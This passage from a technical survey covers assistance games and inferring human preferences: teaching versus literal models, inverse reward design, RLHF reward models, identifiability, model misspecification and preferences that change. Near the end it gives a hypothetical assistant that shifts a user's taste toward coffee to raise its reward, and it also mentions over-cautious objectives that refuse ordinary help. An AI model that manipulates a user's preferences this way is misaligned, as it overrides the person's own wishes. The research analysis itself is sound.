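The walker example shows how this works with α at 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues used. A literal walker takes the grass half the time when it is fine. The learner's probability that the grass is fine is then 1 after a walk on the grass and 0.6 after a walk on the pavement. A teacher who chooses in proportion to these numbers takes the grass 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of the time. As the learner and teacher keep adjusting to each other, the figure settles at two thirds. Always taking the grass is also a fixed point, because the learner then concludes from a walk on the pavement that the grass is not fine. Shafto and colleagues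 note that their equations can have several solutions, and that the teacher's starting policy determines which one the process reaches.

They tested the model on 73 students with a game about rectangles. The teachers saw a rectangle on a board and picked points to help someone else find it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will put two inside points in opposite corners and outside points just beyond the edge. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the teachers' inside points were in the corners and 97% of their outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle. Students who believed a teacher had picked the points tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, as the model also predicts.

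In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) applied the same theory to demonstrations. In one experiment, 58 people moved across a grid to a goal. The grid had orange, purple and cyan squares, and each colour could either be safe or make them lose two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group only earned points for themselves. The other group also knew that someone else would watch their path, apply what they learned from it to a different grid, and add to the first person's bonus.

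People who were showing the task visited a wider variety of safe colours and returned more often to squares they had already crossed, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing the task. The two groups earned about the same reward along the way. When Ho and colleagues gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, it recovered the rewards more accurately from the showing group, even though it assumed that nobody was teaching. This result with real people supports the main finding of the 2016 simulation.

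### The pedagogic human and the pragmatic assistant

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) brought this theory into the assistance game, with one important change to the teacher's goal. In the psychological model, the teacher wants the learner to believe the right thing. The human in the game wants the task to go well, so she teaches only to the extent that a better-informed assistant will increase her reward.

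Let b be the assistant's belief about θ, and let Q be the most that the pair can expect to earn if the human takes action a<sup>H</sup>, the assistant takes action a<sup>R</sup>, and both carry on from there. The human is Boltzmann-rational, and the assistant updates its belief on that assumption:

$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,\, b,\, a^H,\, a^R;\, \theta)}, \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

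The assistant then takes the action with the highest expected Q under its belief. An ordinary IRL learner uses nearly the same formulas, but its Q is the value the human's action would have if she were working alone. Here Q includes what the assistant will do once its belief has changed to b′. This makes the definition circular, because b′ depends on how likely she is to take each action, which depends on Q, which depends on b′. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step of the game and find a fixed point at each step.

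In a simulated kitchen, a human and an assistant prepare soup or salad. Only the salad needs spinach. The human wants soup, but the assistant at first believes she probably wants salad. On the second turn, she waits. A pragmatic assistant infers that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal assistant sees the same actions but never works out what she wants.

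With four recipes and β at 5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal human and an IRL assistant. With β at 1, both pairs did badly, at 29% and 24%, because the human makes so many errors that the assistant can infer little from her actions about which dish she wants, whether or not she is trying to teach.

These figures compare human-assistant pairs, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the human's teaching and how much from the assistant's interpretation. The human also has the demanding job of tracking the assistant's belief, although the model's Boltzmann noise allows for some mistakes in her estimate.

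The problem of conventions from 2016 also remains. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The obvious code is to press the button that matches the object, but the reverse code is also a fixed point. People are good at settling on the obvious choice, which game theorists call a focal point, but the equations give it no advantage over the reverse.

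### A faster way to solve the game

In the 2016 method, the imaginary coordinator had to search through every rule it could give the human for turning her goal into an action. Malik and colleagues found in 2018 that this search was unnecessary.

Their method works backwards from the end of the game and evaluates plans for the assistant. A plan σ consists of an action to take now, a<sup>R</sup>, and a list v that gives a follow-up plan for each thing the human might do. For every state s and every goal θ, the program looks up what each human action would be worth, given the follow-up plan that it would trigger. It assumes that she takes the best one, and records the result as the value of the plan:

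$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = R(s, \theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta)$$

The algorithm compares plans by averaging their values over the assistant's belief about θ. It keeps only the plans that are best for at least one belief, then moves back one step.

One possible plan for the assistant is to do nothing now, then switch on the kettle if the human steps left or the coffee machine if she steps right. Under this plan, a tea drinker does best to step left. The program can work this out without considering what a coffee drinker would do, because the plan fixes the response to each step in advance. With ten drinks and three human actions, the coordinator had to consider 59,049 rules. The program now needs only thirty values for each plan and state, one for each combination of drink and human action. The number of joint actions in the planning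 problem falls from 177,147 to three, which are the assistant's own actions.

Malik and colleagues prove that their faster method still produces an optimal policy. In their cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six in 0.31 seconds. The same change speeds up approximate methods, including planning by tree search.

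It also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. The program already calculates the value of each of her actions, so it can replace the maximum of those values with an average, weighted by how likely she is to take each action given the values. The model of her behavior can be Boltzmann rationality, for example, or a rule that she usually takes the best action but occasionally picks one at random. The designer still has to choose the model and set its parameters.

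Some of the solutions involve pure signalling. In one game, a sandwich needs meat and two portions of bread, and soup needs meat, bread and two portions of tomatoes. The assistant starts with the meat. The human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were working alone, but the assistant knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, so it can infer that she wants a sandwich. It could not have inferred this if she had prepared bread, because both recipes need bread.

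In a simulation with four recipes, Malik and colleagues paired four kinds of human with assistants that each expected one of those kinds. This separates the effect of the human's behavior from the effect of the assistant's expectations. The table gives the percentage of games in which the pair made the right dish.

| How the human behaves | Assistant expects a rational teacher | Expects a noisy teacher | Expects a rational literal human | Expects a noisy literal human |
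|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Rational literal human | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Noisy literal human | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

The human's behaviour matters much more here than the assistant's expectations. When the human teaches, the assistant that expects a rational literal human does as well as the ones that expect teaching. Those assistants clearly outperform only the one that expects a noisy literal human. Much of the advantage that Fisac and colleagues found for their pair may therefore have come from the human's teaching.

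### A pilot study with twelve people

Malik and colleagues also ran what they call a "very preliminary" study of whether real people teach this way. They recruited twelve people aged 18 to 25, ten of them men and ten with a technical background. Each person cooked with two virtual assistants, one that followed the solution to the assistance game and one that used IRL. The assistant moved first, and the pair had only two steps to finish the dish, so the person could not succeed without its help. Each person made four attempts with each assistant, one each with two, three, four and five possible recipes.

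Across all attempts, people succeeded slightly more often with the assistance-game assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The two assistants did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the assistance-game assistant did significantly better with five. Ten of the twelve people preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with.

The experimenters had told participants which assistant was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that did not. These labels may have affected the ratings, and they meant that participants did not have to work out what kind of assistant they had, as a real user would. The clear result also rests on only twelve attempts with each assistant. But many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both. One said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly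 as possible. If people teach even an observer, assuming that they are pedagogic is less risky than it seems.

### When the person is not teaching

Milli and Dragan asked what happens when the assistant is wrong about this. They prove that in any game with a shared reward, the four combinations of literal and pedagogic players have a fixed order. Write U for the payoff, with the human's type first and the assistant's second:

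$$U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{pragmatic})$$

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic human, so it does at least as well with her as the literal assistant does. Second, the pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal assistant as the literal human does, because she teaches to help that assistant. Third, the literal assistant is the best response to a literal human, so the pragmatic assistant cannot do better with her. Mistaking a literal human for a teacher is therefore never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal human, and may be worse.

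In the grass example, with the same prior of 0.75, the assistants guess correctly at these rates:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 75% | 100% |
| Literal human | 75% | 62.5% |

The literal assistant always guesses that the grass is fine. The pragmatic assistant makes no mistakes with a teacher, but when a literal human happens to take the pavement past grass that is fine, the assistant wrongly concludes that the grass is off limits.

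A designer cannot choose between the assistants from the ranking alone, because the choice also depends on how many people teach and how much is at stake in each case. In this example, the pragmatic assistant gains 25 points with a teacher and loses 12.5 with a literal human, so it does better overall if more than a third of people teach. With a prior of 0.9 that the grass is fine, it does better only if more than three quarters of people teach.

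The stronger argument for the literal assistant comes from data. Milli and Dragan gave both kinds of assistant the paths people took through the coloured grid of Ho and colleagues, and had them guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal assistant did with people who were teaching. But the literal assistant was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching. That difference was not significant, but the theory had predicted that the pragmatic assistant would do clearly better with teachers, as it did with simulated ones.

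One possible reason is that some of the people the researchers asked to teach did not do so. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, and the literal assistant's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic assistant would still have been ahead at 90%. The real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways that lowered the pragmatic assistant's accuracy more.

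A more accurate model of the person may not help either. A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' paths far better than either model alone, but a pragmatic assistant that used the mixture guessed no better. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can become better at predicting behaviour and worse for inferring goals. In a kitchen version of their numerical example, an assistant sees three tea drinkers and six coffee drinkers, and one tea drinker and two coffee drinkers stand still rather than step towards a drink. A model that predicts these proportions exactly makes standing still equally likely for both groups, so an assistant with an even prior stays at 0.5. A model that wrongly predicts that coffee drinkers stand still two thirds of the time moves the assistant to 0.67 for coffee. That is the correct probability, but only because the model's error cancels an error in the prior,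 which should have favoured coffee. The example shows that the effect is possible, but not that it caused the poor results on the grid.

Milli and Dragan suggest making assistants that are easier for people to teach, which may mean making them simpler. Their test was limited because the assistants guessed from finished paths, so the teachers had no chance to notice and correct a misunderstanding.

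### A ceiling on what a literal assistant can learn

In July 2026, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac replied to this objection in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that a literal assistant may leave the human with no way to correct it, even in a very simple task.

In one example, a human and an assistant build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more, with the human going first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape L needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

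Let b be the assistant's prior probability that she wants A. A perfectly rational literal human who wants A always places her block at the side. If she wants L, either position is equally good, so she chooses the side half the time. When the literal assistant sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

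With a prior of 0.25, this is 0.5/1.25, or 0.40. L is still more likely, so the assistant puts its block on top and completes the L. If she puts her own block on top instead, the assistant's probability for L rises to 1 and it puts its block at the side, which also completes the L. A human who wants A therefore gets L whichever move she makes.

The formula gives an upper bound because it assumes a perfectly rational human. If the assistant expected her to make errors, a block at the side would be weaker evidence for A. The bound reaches one half when the prior b is one third, so she cannot change the outcome if b is lower. The walker who wanted to warn a literal assistant off the grass faced the same bound, and the prior that the grass was off limits was 0.25, which is below one third.

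Lazarski and Fisac remove the ceiling with one round of best responses. They first consider how a human would act if she knew that her assistant was literal and sometimes made mistakes. Suppose b is 0.25 and the assistant chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β at 1. After a block on top, the assistant is certain that she wants L but still makes the wrong move 12% of the time. After a block at the side, it is unsure and puts its own block at the side 40% of the time. A human who wants L now does better to start on top, earning 1.76 on average, compared with 1.20 for the side. A human who wants A still does better to start at the side.

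The two goals now call for different first moves. A pragmatic assistant that expects this behaviour becomes certain that the goal is A when it sees a block at the side, whatever its prior, and completes the right shape. The pragmatic assistant need not make mistakes itself. But if the human imagined a literal assistant that never made mistakes, both first moves would be equally good for each goal at a prior of 0.25.

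Certainty also requires a perfectly rational human. If the pragmatic assistant expects her to choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 5, a block at the side raises its belief in A from 0.25 to about 0.86, still well above the literal assistant's maximum of 0.40. When the imagined literal assistant makes very few mistakes, the human's two options differ very little, so she has to be far more reliable for her choice to carry the same information.

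They prove that one round is enough to reach an optimal pair of policies in games they call *action-separable*. In these games, the best human actions for each goal are not best for any other goal, and by taking them the pair can get as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The office supplies game from 2016, which was first used to prove that expert demonstration can be suboptimal, does not qualify, because a human who signalled for the mixed batch usually had to give up a little reward. Games with more goals than human actions don't qualify either, since one action cannot single out two goals. For games that do, the calculation is about as fast as planning for a known goal, and the same program checks whether a game qualifies.

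Their experiment was a calculation on the block example. They varied the prior and both players' reliability, and computed what each assistant would believe after a block at the side. As the human became more reliable, the literal assistant's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic assistant's approached certainty. No people took part, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not address Milli and Dragan's finding that real teachers depart from the model.

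They reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the human does, even if its model of her is wrong, giving her more control over the result. The block example shows that this can reduce the average reward. With a prior of 0.25 and a literal human, the literal assistant earns an average of 1.5 and the pragmatic one 1.25, because half the people who want L happen to start at the side and the pragmatic assistant builds them an A. With a human who teaches, the pragmatic assistant earns 2 and the literal one 1.5. As in the grass example, the pragmatic assistant is better on average only if more than a third of people teach.

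But an average does not distinguish failures people can learn to avoid from failures they cannot. Someone who wants L and gets an A from the pragmatic assistant can get an L next time by starting on top. Someone who wants an A from the literal assistant has no first move that will get it, so practice will not help unless the assistant's prior changes. This is a good reason to prefer the pragmatic assistant where correction matters more than average performance, provided that people can discover which move to make.

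## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about preferences, 2017 onwards

The literal and pragmatic assistants interpret a person's actions differently, but both learn only from watching her do the task. People also reveal what they want when they write instructions, choose between two results, push a robot's arm out of the way or switch the robot off. From 2017, researchers at Berkeley worked out how an assistant could learn from these too. Others asked how much an assistant can learn about a person's wishes from any of her behaviour if it does not already know how she turns those wishes into actions.

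### A written reward function as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, not an exact statement of it, because she wrote it with particular situations in mind. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, and her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value because she never thought about it.

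The central assumption is that a designer tends to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by what she really wants. Let w̃ be the feature weights she wrote, w* the true weights, and φ̃ the feature totals that a robot would be expected to run up in training if it followed w̃. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

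where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero whatever she writes. The true weight on lava is multiplied by zero and drops out of the formula. Her reward function therefore tells the robot nothing about lava. It does tell the robot about grass, because a function that rewarded grass would have sent it across the lawn.

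Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and each square of dirt costs 1. The direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses six squares of dirt. If Alice's function happens to give lava a value of 0, a robot that takes it literally values the direct route at 7 and the detour at 4, so it drives into the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design might consider a lava square equally likely to be worth 20 or −20, which makes the direct route worth either 27 or −13.

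The average is still 7, so a robot that planned on the average would drive into the lava too. Acting on the average was the best policy in the apprenticeship game, but that result depends on the prior being correct, and here the robot's prior about lava is a guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each route by the worst of the plausible reward functions. The detour then scores 4 and the route through the lava scores −13, so the robot takes the detour. They acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold if Alice had not thought of that either.

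The researchers tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. When the robot had a separate sensor for each kind of terrain, it avoided the lava reliably. In a harder version, it saw only 50 numbers for each square, none of which stood for lava, and the designer fitted her reward function to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The method still helped, but it did much worse when the designer wrote her function for terrain that a program had already sorted into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find weights on the raw numbers that reproduced behaviour based on the sorted terrain, and work out how uncertain those weights were.

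No real designer took part in these tests. The researchers picked the reward function at random in the simpler version and set the value of each familiar terrain by hand in the harder one. Real designers may make systematic mistakes, which the method's simple model of error does not cover. The method also works only if one of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. For example, if the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wanted.

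Two follow-up papers describe ways to get more evidence from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the machine asks her to compare reward functions and chooses the questions that should reveal most. This did substantially better in new environments than interpreting a single reward function. The method in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets her write a separate reward function for each environment and then combines them, so she doesn't have to find one that works in every environment.

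### Choices from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put written rewards, demonstrations and most other kinds of feedback into one formula. They treat each as a choice c from a set of options C. A rule ψ, which they call the grounding, says what robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability that a person with reward function r chooses c is

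$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to whatever the person could have done.

| What she does | The options | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every path she could have taken | The path she took |
| Compares two results | The two results | The one she picked |
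| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The robot's planned path, smoothly bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | What the robot had done so far, followed by standing still |
| Writes a reward function | Every function she could have written | The behaviour it produces in training |

When the human switches the robot off, for example, it learns that she preferred standing still to the rest of its plan, and can avoid similar plans in future. With two options, the formula gives the same probability of intervention as the off-switch game's model of a fallible human.

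Each kind of feedback has a probability under each reward function, so an assistant can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities, provided the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function. It can also work out which kind of feedback to ask for. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. The person's choice of feedback may be informative as well. If she switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, she probably thought a correction was not enough.

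The formula requires knowing which options the person had, and for most kinds of feedback nobody records them. Suppose the woman in the kitchen takes coffee because the tea tin is empty. An assistant that assumes she could have had tea, and sets β to 3, raises its probability that she prefers coffee from 0.5 to 0.95. The probability should have stayed at 0.5, because without tea she would have taken coffee whichever she preferred.

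### The comparison model behind RLHF

RLHF usually asks a person which of two outputs, y₁ and y₂, is the better response to a prompt. With just these two options, the formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(y_1)}}{e^{\beta r(y_1)} + e^{\beta r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. A program adjusts a neural network, the reward model, until its rewards make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. The program can set β to 1, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A response that scores 1 point higher should then win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher should win 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change them.

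This procedure normally keeps one estimate of the reward and discards the uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that an ordinary reward model gives no measure of how unsure it is. A language model trained to score highly can then drift towards unusual outputs that the reward model overrates. One remedy is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. Hahami and colleagues derive a single rule for this:

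$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log E\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an output a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. With a very large λ, the rule returns the average, 0.6. With λ at 1, it returns 0.18. As λ approaches zero, it returns the lowest score, −1, and the robot in the lava example judged its routes by their lowest scores in the same way. The rule cannot help if all ten models make the same mistake.

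### Three explanations of the same behaviour

All these methods assume a known rule that connects a person's reward to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn both the rule and the reward from behaviour alone. They call the rule a planner. It maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. The machine has to split her policy into a planner and a reward.

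Suppose the machine has watched the woman in the kitchen for so long that it can predict every step she takes. She always goes to the kettle. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Her planner | Her reward | What a helpful assistant would switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: she takes the best action | Tea 1, coffee 0 | The kettle |
| Anti-rational: she takes the worst action | Tea −1, coffee 0 | The coffee machine |
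| Habit: she goes to the kettle whatever she wants | 0 for everything | Either, or neither |

Further observation cannot separate these explanations, because they make identical predictions. Moving the kettle would expose a simple habit of stepping left, but not a habit that specifies what she does in every possible kitchen. The Bayesian calculation in the first section could reject the zero reward only because it assumed that a woman with no preference would step at random. The habit explanation predicts each step with certainty, so no observation counts against it.

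Any reward function is consistent with her behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. An assistant that assumes nothing about her planner can therefore do very badly. If tea and coffee may each be worth anything from −1 to 1, an assistant that always makes tea risks giving her a drink worth −1 when coffee was worth 1, a shortfall of 2. Choosing the drink by coin toss reduces the worst expected shortfall to 1. An earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here, shows that no policy can guarantee an expected shortfall below half the maximum possible.

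Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The habit explanation adds only a reward of zero to that description, so it is about as short as possible. The anti-rational explanation needs only two more minus signs than the rational one, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's reward from its opposite.

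The explanation of a person's behaviour that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases, which are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the accepted explanation is longer, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. Their results also depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation was a single character, but they would have to know that explanation already.

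They conclude that the machine needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake and which rewards are plausible, and that it cannot get these from observation. They compare this with David Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought to be. People can judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

Designers of assistance games can reply that they never proposed to infer preferences without normative assumptions. Boltzmann rationality with a positive β is one such assumption, and it excludes both the anti-rational person and the person who acts purely from habit. A much weaker assumption, that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by doing the opposite, would be enough to exclude the anti-rational person. The theorem doesn't refute this reply, but it means that the designer has to supply the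 assumption and that data can't fully check it. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

### Ambiguity that more observation can remove

Even when the assistant has the right model of the human, several reward functions may fit her behaviour. This ambiguity is less serious, because watching her in other circumstances can reduce it.

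Take a tea drinker who earns 1 at the kettle and 0 for everything else. Compare her with a woman who earns 0.9 for stepping into the middle of the kitchen, 0 at the kettle and −1 at the coffee machine. With γ at 0.9, stepping in from the doorway is worth 0.9 to both of them, and once inside, both value the kettle 1 more than the coffee machine. If they are Boltzmann-rational with the same β, they behave identically. The second reward comes from the first by *potential shaping*, which gives every state a number Φ and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

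$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In this case Φ is 1 in the middle of the kitchen and 0 elsewhere.

The difference does no harm in the original kitchen. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if people are Boltzmann-rational, a reward that fits their behaviour perfectly ranks all policies in that environment the same way the true reward does. But the fitted reward may fail in a new environment. Suppose someone removes both machines. The tea drinker no longer has a reason to go in, while the other woman still gets a reward of 0.9 for doing so. An assistant that had learned the wrong reward would misjudge what to do, but it could discover its error by watching her in the empty kitchen.

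The two women's behaviour also differs when the discount rate changes. On a rushed morning, γ might fall to 0.5. Stepping into the kitchen is then worth 0.5 to the tea drinker and still 0.9 to the other woman. If the alternative is walking away, which is worth 0, and β is 1, the tea drinker goes in 62% of the time and the other woman 71%.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour under every possible transition rule resolves this kind of ambiguity, apart from the scale of the reward and an added constant. Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that much less is enough when a person's choices vary randomly in a known way. Observing her behaviour under two different discount rates, or in environments that differ enough, determines her reward up to a constant. But the observer has to know both discount rates, and can't infer a person's discount rate from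 her behaviour without already knowing something about her reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on this work with a fuller account of the ambiguity that each standard model leaves.

### Which errors about the human matter

Any practical model of a person will be wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper works out which errors an observer with unlimited data can afford:

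| What the observer assumes | What is wrong | What the observer can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| She always acts optimally | Anything | Nothing |
| She is Boltzmann-rational | Only the value of β | The ranking of all policies |
| She is Boltzmann-rational | Her pattern of errors, but she still chooses the best actions most often | Which policies are best |
| Any of the standard models | The discount rate or the transition rule | Nothing |

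The harmless errors are those that keep the person's best action her most frequent one, and a wrong β is among them. With unlimited data the prior no longer matters, so a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, as it did for the maximum-likelihood assistant in the work on obedience.

A wrong discount rate is more damaging because it makes a systematic error look like a preference. Suppose tea is worth 1 to the woman and instant coffee 0.7, and the coffee is beside the door while the kettle is one step further in. She is impatient, with γ at 0.5, so from the doorway tea is worth only 0.5 to her. With β at 1, she takes the coffee 55% of the time. An observer that knows tea is worth 1 to her but assumes a γ of 0.9 can explain this only if coffee is worth 1.1. It concludes that she prefers coffee, and will bring her coffee even when both drinks are equally close.

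Skalse and Abate were surprised by this result, because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. They also note that its main weakness is that it requires the inferred reward to give exactly the same best policies as the true one, when a small error in the discount rate might do only a little harm.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two rewards are. Their measure first removes differences in scale and potential shaping, and is zero only if two rewards rank all policies alike. Comparing the rewards' numbers directly would not work. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its numbers greatly but leaves the best behaviour the same, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate conclude that, even by their measure, very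 mild errors in the model of the human can lead to very large errors in the reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they begin with a similar result. They prove that when actions are continuous, a person can differ from the observer's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still mislead the observer badly. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward parameter θ determines which end she favours. She behaves as the model expects, except that if θ is below 0.001 she is a billion times more likely to pick numbers in one tiny interval. If the interval is narrow enough, her behaviour almost always matches the model. But if the interval lies near 1 and the only number the observer sees falls inside it, the observer concludes that θ is high when it is almost zero.

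Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the point where the observer looks. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the probabilities of a person's actions respond smoothly to her reward, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if she prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred parameters is at most a constant times the average divergence between her behaviour and the model's prediction, so a more accurate model of her behaviour gives a tighter bound on the error.

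The guarantee can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, a true discount rate of 0.8 and an assumed one of 0.9, the paper's formula for impatience allows a divergence of up to 40. By comparison, mistaking a fair coin for one that lands heads 99% of the time gives a divergence of only about 1.6. The paper's experiments are therefore more informative than the formula.

In the first experiments, a simulated person crossed a grid towards a goal of unknown value. She could slip into lava on the way, or settle for a closer square worth 1. Hong and colleagues gradually increased her impatience, or how far she underestimated the 30% chance that a move would go in the wrong direction. They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location by watching a player who misjudged the engines or was still learning. In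 each case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

The researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model of the player started as a nearly perfect pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation. As the model became more accurate, the observer located the landing pad more accurately.

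Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, measure error by the plain difference between parameters, and do not establish when log-concavity holds. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, so the observer could reach few wrong answers. This may explain much of the disagreement. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that a wrong discount rate can be harmless if the observer already knows that only a single transition earns reward. Inference from behaviour is therefore safest when the designer already knows most of the reward, and weakest for an assistant that must learn a person's values in general.

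More realistic models of people can help an observer infer their preferences. Owain Evans and colleagues allowed for people who overvalue the near future, and Sumeet Singh and colleagues for people who dislike risk. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that an observer that knows which bias a person has can sometimes learn more from her than from someone who acts perfectly, because her mistakes reveal things that perfect behaviour would not.

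### Preferences that change

In the original assistance game the person's reward function never changes, and the 2026 learning algorithms allow only changes that the players do not cause, so neither covers an assistant that changes what the person wants.

Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, examined this case in 2024. Suppose that each morning tea is worth 1 to the woman in the kitchen and coffee is worth 0. If the assistant serves her coffee for three mornings, she acquires a taste for it, and each later cup is worth 2. Over ten mornings, tea is worth 10 in total and coffee is worth 14, if each cup counts by her taste on the day. An assistant that maximises this total will change her taste, although she never asked it to and, by her original taste, all ten mornings of coffee are worth 0.

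Judging everything by her original taste would prevent this, but the assistant would then keep serving her tea even if she had come to dislike it without the assistant's influence. A more cautious assistant could act only when the result is better than doing nothing by the standards of every preference she might come to have. It would then refuse much ordinary help, such as teaching her to enjoy something difficult. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious.

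The best reply is that people have preferences about how their own tastes change. Someone may be glad to learn to like opera but resent getting hooked on a game. An assistance game could include these wishes in θ, so that manipulating a person would lower the reward. This handles the coffee example if she objects to having her taste changed. But an assistant with enough influence could also change what she objects to, and the designer would then have to decide which of her wishes about change should count, which is another normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

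### Several people with different preferences

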